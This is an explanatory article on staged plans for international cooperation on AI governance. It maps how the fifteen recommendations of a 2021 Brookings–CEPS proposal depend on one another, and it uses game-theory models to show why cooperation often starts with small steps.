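# Staged paths for international cooperation on AI, and which steps depend on others

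## What a staged path is, and the 2021 proposal that set one out

International cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) covers everything governments do together about the technology, from calls between officials to a laboratory run jointly by several states. A staged path is a plan that puts such steps in sequence. A government can use it to see which steps it could take now, how far each would commit it, and which it cannot take until it has taken others.

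In *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2021) proposed such a path for seven governments: Australia, Canada, the European Union (EU), Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They made fifteen recommendations and set out to give each a suitable depth of cooperation and a rough date. For a few, they also said whether the step depended on other steps. They wrote a year before ChatGPT appeared, and many of their examples concern AI built for a specific task in finance, transport or medicine.

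### Why governments cooperate, and why they stop short of one set of rules

The most common argument is that divergent rules cost money. In *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?*, staff of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, sort these costs into three kinds. A trader has to find out what each country requires, adapt the product, and prove to each administration that it complies. With AI, adapting the product can mean building a separate version of a model for each market. Kerry and colleagues expected small firms to suffer most because they have fewer engineers and lawyers.

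Solid numbers are scarce. Kerry and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that divergent rules cost the financial industry about $780 billion a year. The OECD takes that figure from a 2018 publication by an accountants' federation and a business group and describes it as a "perceived" cost, so it rests on impressions and covers only finance. There is a firmer figure for chemicals. Under an OECD arrangement, countries accept each other's safety test data, and the OECD estimates that less testing and common safety tools save more than €309 million a year. The OECD calls this a rare case in which anyone has quantified both the benefits and the costs.

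Governments also have a reason to cooperate on research, because AI needs data, computing power and skilled people in quantities that favour pooling. Kerry and colleagues cite an analysis in which international teams wrote 27.8 percent of AI papers as of 2019. For shared computing they point to CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose particle collider relies on a grid of 170 computing centres in 42 countries. Since then, the case for pooling has probably grown stronger for countries such as Canada or Singapore and weaker for the United States. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) relays an estimate by a United Nations (UN) scientific panel that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 percent, which leaves about a tenth for everybody else.

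Some harms are also beyond the reach of any one country's rules. The OECD's standard examples are pandemics, air pollution and banking crises. AI adds cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. Participants in a July 2026 discussion, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, counted both among the risks on which international forums now largely agree. Competition between countries makes this worse, since a government can attract investment by loosening its rules and so push its neighbours to do the same. Kerry and colleagues wrote less about such dangers than about trade, and called AI's safety and security risks under-researched. They also wanted to offer a democratic counterweight to China's use of AI for surveillance, without shutting China out of research or standards.

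Kerry and colleagues thought complete convergence on AI rules was unlikely, even among seven friendly governments. The EU had proposed a single law for all sectors, the United States preferred to regulate sector by sector, and Singapore relied on voluntary guidance. These choices reflected different legal traditions, including whether a state checks products before sale or leaves the courts to deal with harm afterwards. Kerry and colleagues still saw an opening, because AI policy was new everywhere and governments could align it more easily before they had finished writing their laws.

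Events since 2021 have supported the proposal's pessimism more than its hope. According to Tanner and colleagues, a US executive order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily provide up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and expressly does not require licensing. The EU has a binding AI Act, but this summer it deferred the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months.

Identical rules may not be a good goal anyway. The OECD points out that they limit each country's right to decide for itself, can fit local conditions badly, and can discourage experiments in how to regulate. Its 2013 stocktaking, *International Regulatory Co-operation*, had already described governments in many fields moving away from full harmonisation towards looser tools. In *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026) report a further worry from an April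 2026 discussion, that governments that insist on agreement may settle on whatever the least demanding of them will accept.

### The Forum for Cooperation on AI

Both of those 2026 discussions took place in the Forum for Cooperation on AI (FCAI), the body behind the 2021 proposal. Two think tanks, the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels, founded it in 2019. It began as a transatlantic dialogue among Canada, the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, and later added Australia, Japan and Singapore. Together the seven accounted for almost half of world output. Officials meet with people from companies, universities and civil society, and under the forum's rules participants may not attribute remarks to the speaker.

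The October 2021 report grew out of eight roundtables that the forum held in the year from June 2020. In December 2022 participants reviewed what had come of the recommendations. As the technology changed, the forum turned to generative AI in 2023, government testing of advanced models in 2024 and the energy demands of data centres in 2025. Brookings lists the session of 31 March 2026 as the twenty-ninth, and others followed on 26 April and 23 July.

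The FCAI cannot bind anyone. Five researchers made the recommendations with input from officials, but no government signed them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft donated to Brookings, and Google and Microsoft also donated to CEPS. Both institutions state that no donation influenced the findings, but a reader may want to know about the donations when the subject is what regulation costs companies.

Governments do the actual cooperating elsewhere, mostly in five places:

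- The OECD adopted principles for AI in 2019 and tracks national AI policies.
- The G7, a group of seven large democracies with the EU taking part, runs the Hiroshima AI Process, which includes a framework for reporting on how organisations manage AI risks.
- The UN takes in nearly every state, and representatives of more than 170 countries came to its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, according to the EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), an account by the EU's diplomatic service.
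- Standards bodies such as ISO, IEC and IEEE write voluntary technical standards, which governments increasingly cite in their laws.
- The network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, links government bodies that test advanced models, some of which have since changed their names.

### Five levels of depth, with one product carried through them

Kerry and colleagues measure depth on a scale of five levels: exchange of good practices, cooperation, mutual recognition, full alignment or harmonisation, and joint action. They list the levels in one sentence without defining them. The OECD defines mutual recognition and harmonisation, and readers can infer the meaning of the others from how Kerry and colleagues use them.

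Suppose an American company makes software that marks suspected tumours on chest scans, and wants to sell it in Japan too. The United States sorts medical devices into three classes and Japan into four. A product's class determines how much checking it needs before sale. Some products need only the maker's own assurance, some need certification by an outside body, and some need the regulator's approval. Unless the two governments cooperate, the company has to go through both systems from the beginning.

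In an *exchange of good practices*, the two regulators tell each other how they work. They might compare how they handle software that changes after approval, a problem the US Food and Drug Administration addressed in a 2019 discussion paper. Each then does as it likes. They give up only staff time and some privacy about their own mistakes. The company gains nothing at once, but over the years the two regulators' questions may become more alike.

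*Cooperation* is the vaguest word on the scale. It means working together regularly while each side keeps its own rules and decisions. The regulators could promise to warn each other when the software misses tumours and to consult each other before changing their requirements, but the company would still need two approvals. The regulators would have to share confidential information, and each would lose some freedom to act without notice.

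*Mutual recognition* means accepting another country's test or certificate as equivalent while each country keeps its own rules. In the usual form, an American laboratory checks the software against Japanese requirements, Japan accepts the result, and the United States does the same for Japanese laboratories. Each government gives up checking the software again itself. In a bolder form, Japan would admit the software because it satisfies American rules, and so would give up part of its say over what counts as safe enough at home. This form is rare outside the EU and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Recognition can also run one way. In April 2020, during a mask shortage, the US Food and Drug Administration let American health workers use respirators that met other countries' requirements, without a treaty or any favour in return.

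Under *harmonisation*, countries adopt the same rules. The United States and Japan would use one set of device classes and ask for the same evidence about scan-reading software. Neither could then change its rules alone without undoing the agreement, even if Japan, for instance, wanted trials on Japanese patients that the common rules did not require. The company could build one product for both markets, but it might still have to seek approval in each, because each country would enforce the common rules for itself. Even inside the EU, member states write directives into their own law and enforce them separately, and the OECD finds that differences in enforcement can be costly.

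*Joint action* means that governments do one thing together. The two countries could pool scans from their hospitals, build a single test set and use it to test every such product in a jointly funded laboratory. More ambitiously, they could open one office to assess products for both markets. The European Medicines Agency does something close to this with around 50 national authorities, and in 2019 it recommended 66 new medicines for approval. Joint action requires governments to spend money, share control of their data and give up the option of reaching a different answer.

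The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, describes a trade-off along scales like this one: sharing information requires little but may save companies little, while harmonisation can save them a great deal but gets harder with every country that joins. Joint action doesn't fit this pattern well. Kerry and colleagues place it beyond harmonisation through supranational institutions, the deepest mechanism in the OECD's 2013 list, which they reproduce. Yet a shared set of test scans would commit two governments to far less than a common statute. Because the commitment varies so much between joint projects, joint action's place at the top of the scale is only approximate.

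### Depth, date and dependence

Kerry and colleagues used the five levels to describe how deep cooperation goes, not the order in which governments should act. They wanted the seven governments to agree on a common definition of AI, broad enough to favour no particular technique. They said this required joint action, the deepest level, but thought governments could do it in a relatively short time. It was urgent because the EU's AI Act was going through the legislature with its own definition and other countries were drafting laws too. Once each had fixed its wording in law, agreement would be much harder to reach. Shallow steps can also be slow. Kerry and colleagues thought governments could soon start exchanging experience of their own use of AI, but that collecting it all would take longer.

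Mutual recognition is lower on the scale than alignment, but it may require some alignment first. The OECD finds that mutual recognition agreements work only in sectors where the rules already differ little, and between countries that trust each other's regulators. The United States and Japan might therefore need to bring their requirements for scan-reading software closer together before they could usefully accept each other's tests.

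A step's dependence on other steps is separate from its depth and its date. A *prerequisite* is a step that governments must take before they can take a later one. Japan cannot responsibly accept certificates from American laboratories until it can tell which laboratories are competent. An *enabling step* makes another step easier or more valuable but is not required for it. Common terms for the software's errors would let each country read the other's test reports more quickly, but the two could use a conversion table instead. A *stand-alone step* is one that governments can take whatever happens to the others. The two regulators can go on warning each other about missed tumours even if every other negotiation between them fails.

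A stand-alone step can still help other steps, as those warnings would if they taught each regulator to trust the other's work. It can also benefit from steps it does not depend on. Kerry and colleagues propose a platform for sharing the results of regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products. They say the platform is independent of their other recommendations but would be more useful if governments' approaches to risk converged.

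Elsewhere, the 2021 proposal says that one step "depends on" another without saying whether governments could still take it with more work. The difference matters most when talks stall. If Japan and the United States cannot agree on how to vet laboratories, recognition of certificates has to wait, but if they cannot agree on terms for errors, they can commission the conversion table and carry on.

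## Which recommendations depend on others

The table below collects what Kerry and colleagues say in their 2021 proposal about how its fifteen recommendations relate, along with the level and date of each step. Their remarks are scattered, mostly through the last chapter, and the proposal has no diagram showing which recommendations a government should take up first. The rows follow the proposal's order. Brookings' *Why international cooperation matters in the development of artificial intelligence strategies*, a short introduction to the proposal, sorts the recommendations into regulation (R1 to R10), technical standards (R11 to R14) and research (R15).

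| Recommendation | Level of cooperation | Time frame | Relation to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1. Consider international cooperation when drafting national AI policies | None named; single declarations, later perhaps a joint one | Short | Builds trust for later cooperation |
| R2. Refine a common approach to responsible AI | Enhanced cooperation | Short | R5 depends partly on it; can feed guidance for sectors (R6) |
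| R3. Agree on a broad definition of AI that favours no technique | Joint action | Short | A step towards cooperation on regulation, standards and research |
| R4. Agree on the contours of a risk-based approach | Alignment | Short for general agreement, longer for risk classes | R5 depends on it; helps standards work; could lead to common audits |
| R5. Establish redlines | None named | No date; a short list first, then additions | Depends on R4 and on the degree of alignment on R2 |
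| R6. Strengthen cooperation within sectors, starting with the most developed | Cooperation | Short | Gains from alignment on principles and risk; combines with R7 and R10 |
| R7. Create a joint platform for regulatory learning | Exchange of good practices | Short | Independent, but worth more if approaches converge |
| R8. Exchange practices on AI in government | Exchange and cooperation | Short to start, longer to collect experience | Can stand alone or join a wider framework |
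| R9. Cooperate on accountability | Cooperation | None | Depends on how far frameworks converge, and in what direction; combines with R6 and audit standards |
| R10. Assess how AI and international data rules affect each other | Exchange | None | Belongs on the agenda of the other exchanges; privacy technology could become joint research |
| R11. Develop international standards step by step | None named | No date; vocabulary first | R3 and R4 help |
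| R12. Coordinate on standards and encourage Chinese participation | Cooperation | None | May use trade measures |
| R13. Extend trade rules to AI standards | None named | No date; smaller trade deals first, the World Trade Organization later | Could tie a place in standards work to trade commitments |
| R14. Fund participation in standards bodies | None named | None | Speeds up standards work |
| R15. Develop criteria and governance for large joint research projects | None named | Short | Independent; can help settle other disagreements |

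The table has blanks where the proposal gives no date or level. Kerry and colleagues gave an early date for eight recommendations and no date for the other seven, which include all those on standards. Six recommendations have no level. Kerry and colleagues didn't give any recommendation the level of mutual recognition, because they left that subject for a later discussion.

Kerry and colleagues' summary on the Brookings website is even less helpful because it omits that redlines depend on two other steps, that accountability depends on convergence, and that joint research doesn't depend on other steps. It describes redlines only as a gradual process, so someone who reads just the summary could easily think governments might start on them immediately.

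### Redlines and the agreement on risk

The recommendation that most clearly depends on others is to agree on redlines, the uses of AI that governments would jointly prohibit. Kerry and colleagues write that agreeing on them "depends on fundamental alignment on a risk-based approach" and on how far governments share a view of responsible AI. They don't explain why, but the reason can be inferred. A risk-based approach ranks uses of AI by the harm they could do, and redlines mark the top of that ranking, where no safeguard is good enough. Governments that count different harms, or weigh them differently, will put different uses at the top.

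General agreement on a risk-based approach may not be enough for governments to agree on redlines. Kerry and colleagues thought governments could reach such general agreement soon, since the EU and the United States both already endorsed the idea. But the two meant different things by it. The EU's draft AI Act focused on safety and fundamental rights, while the White House budget office told American agencies to ask whether an AI application's expected harm exceeded its expected benefit. For example, the EU's draft classed some camera systems that identify passers-by in public squares as an unacceptable risk. An American agency could follow its own risk-based guidance and still allow those systems if it judged that they prevented enough crime. To agree on a redline for them, the EU and the United States would have to settle whether benefits count at all once a use threatens a basic right.

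The first few redlines may need less agreement than Kerry and colleagues suggest. Governments can ban a single use by name, each for its own reasons. In April 2021, the EU proposed a ban on social scoring by governments without waiting for the other six members of the forum, and Kerry and colleagues suggest starting with a short list that includes it. But without a shared view of risk, governments cannot easily use a common rule to add new uses to the list as they appear. Agreement on risk is therefore probably a prerequisite for expanding the list, but only an enabling step for the first one or two entries.

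R4 and R5 also partly depend on each other. Kerry and colleagues call redlines a key element of any system of risk classes, so governments that negotiate the classes are already negotiating part of the redlines. A plan that puts R4 and R5 in separate years would therefore be hard to follow. Governments' later work on definitions and prohibited uses overlapped in much the same way.

### Steps that gain from agreement but can start without it

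Accountability (R9) covers market oversight, enforcement and audits, which check whether an AI system meets its requirements. Kerry and colleagues say what governments could gain from cooperating on accountability depends on how far their frameworks converge and in what direction. Yet in an earlier chapter they say that whatever framework a country adopts, there will be plenty of scope for auditing.

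The two statements are compatible if one separates audit methods from the duty to have an audit. Engineers in Canada and Singapore can compare ways of testing hiring software for bias even if their countries share no law on it. But for both governments to accept the same audit, they must also agree on what it has to prove and who may carry it out. The EU's 2021 draft required an outside assessor for remote biometric identification and for high-risk AI inside products that safety law already covered. It let makers of other high-risk systems check themselves. A government that insisted on outside assessors for hiring software would find a European company's check of its own product of little use. Convergence is therefore needed for common audits, but not for exchanging methods.

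Government purchasing can partly substitute for new laws, because a ministry can write audit requirements into its contracts. Kerry and colleagues thought cooperation on procurement could spur convergence in auditing. The exchange on AI in government (R8) therefore helps enable accountability, though their final list omits this link.

Sectoral cooperation (R6) depends less on the other recommendations. Agreement on principles and risk would help regulators coordinate, but those in health, transport and finance already have established rules to work from and need not wait for a general theory of AI risk. Their work may help produce one. Kerry and colleagues suggest that mature rules in finance and health could serve as a model for other sectors. They also want to combine sectoral cooperation with the platform for regulatory learning (R7) and the work on data rules (R10). For example, health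 regulators who share results from supervised trials of diagnostic software would need to know what patient data they may send across the border.

Kerry and colleagues wanted standards bodies to develop standards (R11) in stages, beginning with vocabulary, because a committee that disagrees about what "bias" means cannot write a test for it. Standards on how AI systems work and how companies should manage them would come later, after people had gained experience with real products. The timing therefore depends partly on the technology, which no government controls. Governments and standards bodies don't have to wait for each other to finish, though each can help the other. A common definition (R3) and agreement on risk (R4) would make the committees' work easier, and audit frameworks from standards bodies can help governments decide how to assess risk and who should do it.

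The proposal lists no prerequisite for the definition of AI (R3). Kerry and colleagues call the definition a building block for regulatory cooperation and say its breadth matters more if governments also adopt a risk-based approach (R4). They give no reason, but one possibility is that a broad definition covers a lot of harmless software, most of which the risk classes would then exempt. Without risk classes, a government would be tempted to exclude that software by narrowing the definition. Failure on R4 could therefore make R3 harder to maintain, although the proposal doesn't say that the definition depends on a risk-based approach.

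Among the remaining standards recommendations, more funding for academics and small firms (R14) would speed up drafting, and each government can provide it alone. Trade rules (R13) would take effect more slowly. Under a World Trade Organization agreement, members should base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those standards are ineffective or inappropriate. The agreement covers only goods, but Kerry and colleagues expected most AI standards to apply to services. Governments could negotiate an extension to services at any time, but it would change little until relevant AI standards existed. Kerry and colleagues also propose trade measures as one way to penalize anyone who stalls standards work for strategic ends, a concern they raise under Chinese participation (R12). The governments would first need to agree on what they want from China in the standards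 bodies, and in 2021 officials and companies had quite different views on this.

### Steps that governments can take on their own

Kerry and colleagues describe the platform for regulatory learning (R7) and joint research (R15) as independent of the other recommendations. They say that governments could set up the exchange on AI in government (R8) as a stand-alone initiative. Each description is more accurate for a modest version of the step than for an ambitious one.

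In its modest form, the platform is a shared library of results from regulatory sandboxes, which does not depend on other steps. By 2021, data protection authorities in the United Kingdom, Norway and France had each set up a sandbox for AI that uses personal information. The British authority could learn from a French trial even if the two countries' rules differed, so long as the French recorded what they had tried and what happened. Kerry and colleagues also had in mind a joint sandbox, where developers might one day go through a trial in a single country and have the result count in all participating countries. This does depend on other steps. Governments would have to align the design of their trials, and Kerry and colleagues say that joint sandboxes would become possible with progress on risk management.

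The exchange on AI in government is similar. Every government buys software and can describe what it bought and how well it worked. Agreeing on common purchasing requirements is harder, because the seven governments would have to settle many of the questions about fairness and oversight that they face in regulation.

Joint research arguably doesn't depend on the other recommendations. Governments need not settle their differences beforehand, the argument goes, because a shared project gives them a practical reason to do so. However, the proposal's chapter on data shows that some projects do have a prerequisite. A project on disease needs patient records, and in April 2021 three networks of European academies concluded that there was "no workable mechanism for sharing health data for public sector research" beyond the EU and its closest neighbours. A medical project using European data would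 therefore need progress on data rules (R10) first, or a technique that avoids moving the records. A climate project would mostly avoid this problem.

The forum's next move fits this reading. According to Brookings' *AI cooperation on the ground*, a roundtable in February 2022 considered climate change, public health, the measurement of economic growth, and privacy-enhancing technologies, which let researchers analyse data while protecting the people in it. The resulting paper recommended climate monitoring and the privacy technologies. Climate monitoring needs few personal records, and the privacy technologies could make such records easier to share. The choice may have had nothing to do with data law, but it avoided that obstacle. The forum held the roundtable only four months after the earlier recommendation, so the planning, at least, did not have to wait for anything, though a funded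 project would still take much more than a roundtable and a paper.

A government can also make the general commitment to cooperation (R1) by itself. Canada had already put international cooperation into its guidance on assessing the impact of regulations. The commitment may build trust and lead officials to consult each other earlier, which would help with nearly all the other recommendations, but none of them requires it. For example, a ministry whose government has made no such commitment can still contribute to a library of sandbox results. Brookings calls R1 a foundation for the recommendations on regulation, which therefore seems too strong.

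### The map, and an order that follows from it

Redlines depend heavily on agreement on risk (R4) and on the common approach to responsible AI (R2). Sectoral cooperation, accountability and standards depend less strongly on agreement on risk, and some of these dependencies run both ways. Regulation, standards and joint research depend slightly on the definition of AI. Standards also depend on funding, and joint research projects that use personal data depend on data rules. The sandbox library and the exchange on AI in government don't depend on any other recommendation.

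Kerry and colleagues never turn these relations into a schedule. A workable one might look like this:

1. **At once.** Governments set up the sandbox library and the exchange on AI in government, choose a research project, study the obstacles in data law and pay for wider participation in standards bodies. Health, transport and finance regulators start to meet. Standards committees work on vocabulary. Negotiators open talks on principles, the definition and risk in the same months.
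2. **After general agreement on risk and principles.** Governments publish a first short list of redlines and begin work on common risk classes. Officials who have been comparing audit methods start to draft common criteria.
3. **After agreement on risk classes.** Governments can negotiate common audits and joint sandboxes, lengthen the list of redlines by a shared rule, and write trade commitments that refer to finished standards.

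The first stage includes the talks on risk, which are the hardest negotiation, as well as the easiest exchanges. The talks should not wait until the other independent steps are done, because nothing blocks them, they will probably take a long time, and more of the list depends on them than on any other step. The definition also belongs in the first stage because it has to come before national laws.

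### What a two-year delay would do

Suppose the seven governments plan to reach general agreement on risk by the end of the first year and publish their first redlines by the end of the second, but they don't reach agreement until the end of the third. If the proposal is right about the dependency, the redlines will be delayed until the end of the fourth year. This is true even if the governments finish the common principles on time, because the redlines depend on both the agreement and the principles.

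Without shared risk categories, sectoral cooperation slows down but does not stop. Health regulators can still compare how they approve software that reads scans. It is harder for regulators to discuss lending software with data protection authorities, because one country may treat the software as high-risk and another may have no such category. They can translate between the two systems, but this takes extra meetings.

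As described above, only part of the work on accountability can continue. Auditors still exchange test methods, but nobody can say which systems a common audit should cover. In the standards bodies, the vocabulary committee carries on as before, but a committee on risk management must either wait or write a standard loose enough to fit every national scheme. The loose standard would be ready sooner but would probably guarantee less.

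Meanwhile, governments can start the sandbox library, the exchange on AI in government and joint research in the first year, as planned. By the time there is agreement on risk, they could have two years of trial results and purchasing experience. Some of this might help the stalled talks, since negotiators could argue about systems that officials had tested. If the library were two years late instead, it would delay hardly anything else on the list.

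The example is too optimistic in treating the delay as time that governments simply add to the schedule. In practice, legislatures would keep passing laws during those two years, each with its own risk classes, and companies would spend money on complying with them. Governments would then face a harder negotiation than the one they had postponed, so a two-year delay to R4 could become permanent. Delaying the exchange on AI in government by two years would mean losing only about two years of exchange.

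### Chains and odds

When each step depends on the one before it, the chance of completing them all can be much lower than the chance of completing any one. Suppose governments want a common audit for high-risk AI. They must agree on a risk-based approach, then on common risk classes, and then on what an audit of each class should check. If each step has a 70 percent chance of success once the previous one has succeeded (an invented figure), the chance of getting the common audit is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent.

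Now suppose the governments try the sandbox library, the exchange on AI in government and a joint research project. Each again has a 70 percent chance of succeeding, and none affects the others. The chance that all three fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or just under 3 percent, so they have about a 97 percent chance of at least one success.

The 34 percent and 97 percent figures are not directly comparable, because the first is the chance that the whole chain succeeds and the second is the chance that at least one independent step does. The chance that all three independent steps succeed is also 34 percent. The two plans differ in what remains after a failure. If the first step of the chain fails, the governments have nothing, so their chance of at least one success is only 70 percent. On average, they complete about 1.5 steps of the chain, compared with 2.1 of the independent steps.

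The 97 percent figure also holds only if failures are unrelated, which is doubtful when the same seven governments are involved in all three projects. A trade dispute or a change of government in Washington could stop all three at once. If such a breakdown has a one-in-five chance of happening, and each project still has a 70 percent chance of success overall, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 80 percent.

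The odds also leave out how much each success is worth. If a common audit were worth ten times as much as any of the independent steps, a 34 percent chance of it would be worth 3.4 of them, more than the 2.1 that the governments could expect from trying all three. So the calculation is a good argument for starting the independent steps early, but it gives little reason to neglect the chain, since governments with enough staff can do both.

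### How far to trust the map

The map rests on the five researchers' judgement. Kerry and colleagues do not explain how they decided that one step depended on another, and they report no comparison with earlier agreements in other fields. They acknowledge part of this gap, since their questions for future discussion include what experience suggests about the preconditions for each form of regulatory cooperation and how to build a path from softer to more structured forms. Officials should therefore treat the arrows as informed guesses. They should be even more wary of assuming that steps without an arrow between them are independent, because the final list omits the links from procurement to audits and from data rules to medical research.

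The proposal ends with a table that matches the recommendations to seven topics for later dialogues. The table shows which subjects the forum might discuss in the same meeting, not which step must come first. Readers could mistake its groupings for dependencies. For instance, it lists redlines and accountability alongside joint research, although Kerry and colleagues call joint research independent. The commitment to cooperation appears under all seven topics.

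The recommendation numbers are also inconsistent, so it is safer to cite a recommendation by its title. In their passage on data governance, Kerry and colleagues refer to joint research as "R17", though the list stops at R15. The table of topics has two items numbered R12, and one of them, an analysis of what further AI standards governments need, is not in the list. Brookings numbers Chinese participation as recommendation 13 instead of 12. These inconsistencies are probably left over from a longer draft, and they don't affect the argument.

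A better test of the plan is whether anyone followed it, and the forum itself mostly did not. Of the forum sessions Brookings lists from October 2022 to March 2026, one dealt with standards and a couple compared national rules. None had China, government use of AI, data governance or a trade agreement as its main subject, although these were four of the seven topics planned in 2021. Newer subjects, such as generative AI, had replaced them. This suggests that a new technology can rearrange a staged plan faster than governments can work through it, though it is little evidence of whether the plan's dependencies were right.

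Three of the five researchers later placed less importance on the order of steps. In *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025), Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues argue that the problems of advanced AI "do not lend themselves to systematically ordered resolution". They prefer many overlapping efforts, some of which will fail, to a single structure that could fail all at once. Their main example is the G7's response to ChatGPT. Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from the main developers, and the G7 used these as the basis for a code of conduct late that year. In 2024 the OECD completed a system for companies to report on how they apply the code.

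The example only partly supports them. Governments did all this without first agreeing on common risk classes, which counts against any plan that delays everything until R4 is complete. But the steps had to happen in order, since the OECD could not have built a system for reporting on the code before the code existed. Kerry and colleagues acknowledge this when they say that such efforts build on each other but also exist independently. Particular steps do depend on others, even if a master plan for all of AI policy is not much use.

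The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) still proposes a sequenced roadmap, anchored in the UN. Any new attempt would have to include steps that the 2021 list lacks. None of its fifteen recommendations is specifically about getting companies to disclose what they know about their own models. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in the forum's April 2026 discussion described transparency and disclosure as the foundation that makes voluntary frameworks work.

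The 2021 map also covers only the order of the steps, and assumes that the same seven governments take all of them. For some subjects, who agrees first matters more than which step comes first. Kerry and colleagues wrote in 2025 that guardrails for military AI have to begin with the United States and China, because no wider consensus is possible until those two agree. China is not a member of the forum, so neither R4 nor any other agreement among the seven could replace an agreement between the United States and China.

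## Why starting small can build cooperation, and when it fails

Kerry and colleagues expected a general commitment to cooperate (R1) to build trust for later steps. But two governments could share sandbox results for years without learning whether either would keep a promise that required a sacrifice. Economists have studied since the 1980s how small first steps help partners who are unsure of each other, and political scientists have studied similar questions in treaties. Their work supports starting small only under conditions that a treaty schedule can easily fail to meet.

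### Why smaller stakes are not enough

The usual model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two governments decide each round whether to keep an agreement or cheat. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) used a laboratory version in *Starting Small*. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 4 and the other earns nothing. In a single round, a player earns more by cheating, whatever the partner does.

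If the rounds continue with no known end, the threat of losing future cooperation can keep both sides honest. Suppose each government cooperates until the other cheats, and then never cooperates again. Let δ be the value a government puts on the next round compared with this one, so that 0.9 means a patient government and 0.1 an impatient one. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth 4 now and 1 in every later round, or 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation holds if δ is at least one third. Writing T for the payoff from cheating a cooperator, R for joint cooperation and P for joint cheating, the general condition is:

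δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

If every payoff is divided by ten, the right-hand side becomes (0.4 − 0.3) / (0.4 − 0.1), which is still one third because the scale cancels out. A government that is too impatient to keep a large agreement is therefore also too impatient to keep a smaller one with every payoff scaled down equally. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, get the same result in a trust game, where one player sets the size of a project and the other decides whether to betray.

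In practice, first steps usually differ from the full agreement in more than scale. If two governments share summaries of test results instead of the models themselves, they remove most of what a cheater could steal but keep some of the benefit of cooperating. The payoff from cheating (T) then falls further than the payoff from mutual cooperation (R), which makes the condition for cooperation easier to meet.

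Rising stakes also make future rounds worth more relative to the current one. A government with a δ of 0.3 falls just short of the required third. If all payoffs grow by 20 percent a round, the next round counts for 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36, which is enough. But growth has to stop eventually, and then the government will cheat. A partner who can foresee this has no reason to trust it in the round before, or in any earlier round. So if the first step is an exact scaled-down version of the later ones and the growth has an end, the benefit of starting small must come from what the partners learn about each other or from limiting their losses while they learn.

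### What a trial is worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 0.6 probability that its partner is reliable. At full stakes, the government gains 1 if the partner is reliable and loses 2 if the partner betrays it (all three figures are invented). Starting at full stakes has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so the government should refuse.

The government could instead start with a trial at one tenth of the stakes. The trial is worth 0.06 − 0.08 = −0.02. If unreliable partners betray during the trial, the government moves to full stakes only with a reliable partner, which adds 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The whole plan is then worth 0.58.

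The comparison is a little unfair because the trial plan has two rounds. A government that began at full stakes could also continue to a second round only if it wasn't betrayed in the first, and its two rounds would be worth −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4. The trial is still better by 0.18 because the government risks less while it learns whether the other side will cooperate.

This advantage disappears when the partner is probably reliable. At a probability of 0.9, two rounds at full stakes are worth 1.6 and the trial plan is worth only 0.97, because its first round brings just a tenth of the benefit. With these payoffs, the government should skip the trial if it puts the probability that its partner is reliable above two-thirds. A very suspicious government can make the trial even smaller. Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* analyses long partnerships in which the stakes grow over time, and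 finds that trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at first.

A trial can also show whether a partner is competent. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) studies firms that place a trial order with a supplier in a developing country to learn whether the supplier can fill a large one. Governments have the same problem when a partner sincerely promises to test AI models but may lack the engineers to do it. Incompetence is probably easier to discover than bad faith, because a dishonest partner can perform well until the stakes are higher, but a partner without engineers can't.

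### Partners who wait

The figure of 0.58 assumes that unreliable partners betray early, but a clever one would behave well in the trial and betray at full stakes. If they all do this, the government gains 0.1 in the trial but learns nothing, because every partner passes, and it then expects to lose 0.2 at full stakes. Even if only three quarters of unreliable partners pass, a successful trial raises the probability that the partner is reliable from 60 to 67 percent, which is just enough to break even at full stakes.

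Hua and Watson illustrate the difficulty with a manager and a new worker. If the manager hands out responsibility quickly, a worker who means to shirk will wait for an important project. To see how slowly the manager has to go, suppose that in their game cooperation gives the worker 1 per unit of stakes in each round, betrayal gives 10 per unit and ends the relationship, and the discount factor δ is 0.8. At constant stakes, permanent cooperation is worth only 5 per unit, so this worker will betray the manager at some point.

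If the stakes will jump from a tenth to full in the next round, the partner can betray now for 1, or cooperate now for 0.1 and betray next round for 10. At a δ of 0.8, waiting is worth 8.1, so the partner waits. It will betray at once only if the stakes grow by less than 12.5 percent a round. At that pace, going from a tenth of the stakes to full stakes takes about twenty rounds, or twenty years if each round is an annual summit.

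Slow schedules have a further problem. Once the unreliable partners have betrayed it and left, the government would like to go straight to full stakes with the others. But if partners expect it to do that, the unreliable ones will wait until then to betray it. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, reliable and unreliable partners separate quickly in the most efficient outcomes, and Watson contrasts this with what happens when the partners can renegotiate. Hua and Watson let the player who sets the stakes revise the plan at any time, and find that the stakes still start small and rise gradually to their maximum. This is an argument for governments to write the dates of later steps into the first agreement and keep to them even after a good year.

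A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research awards, applies the idea to arms reductions and troop withdrawals. It argues that countries seldom make one huge agreement quickly because if one side cheated, the result would be disastrous for the side that kept its word. That is a good reason to limit exposure, but early compliance may reveal little about a government's intentions, since one planning to cheat in the last phase has every reason to comply in the earlier ones.

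### The gradualism experiment and others like it

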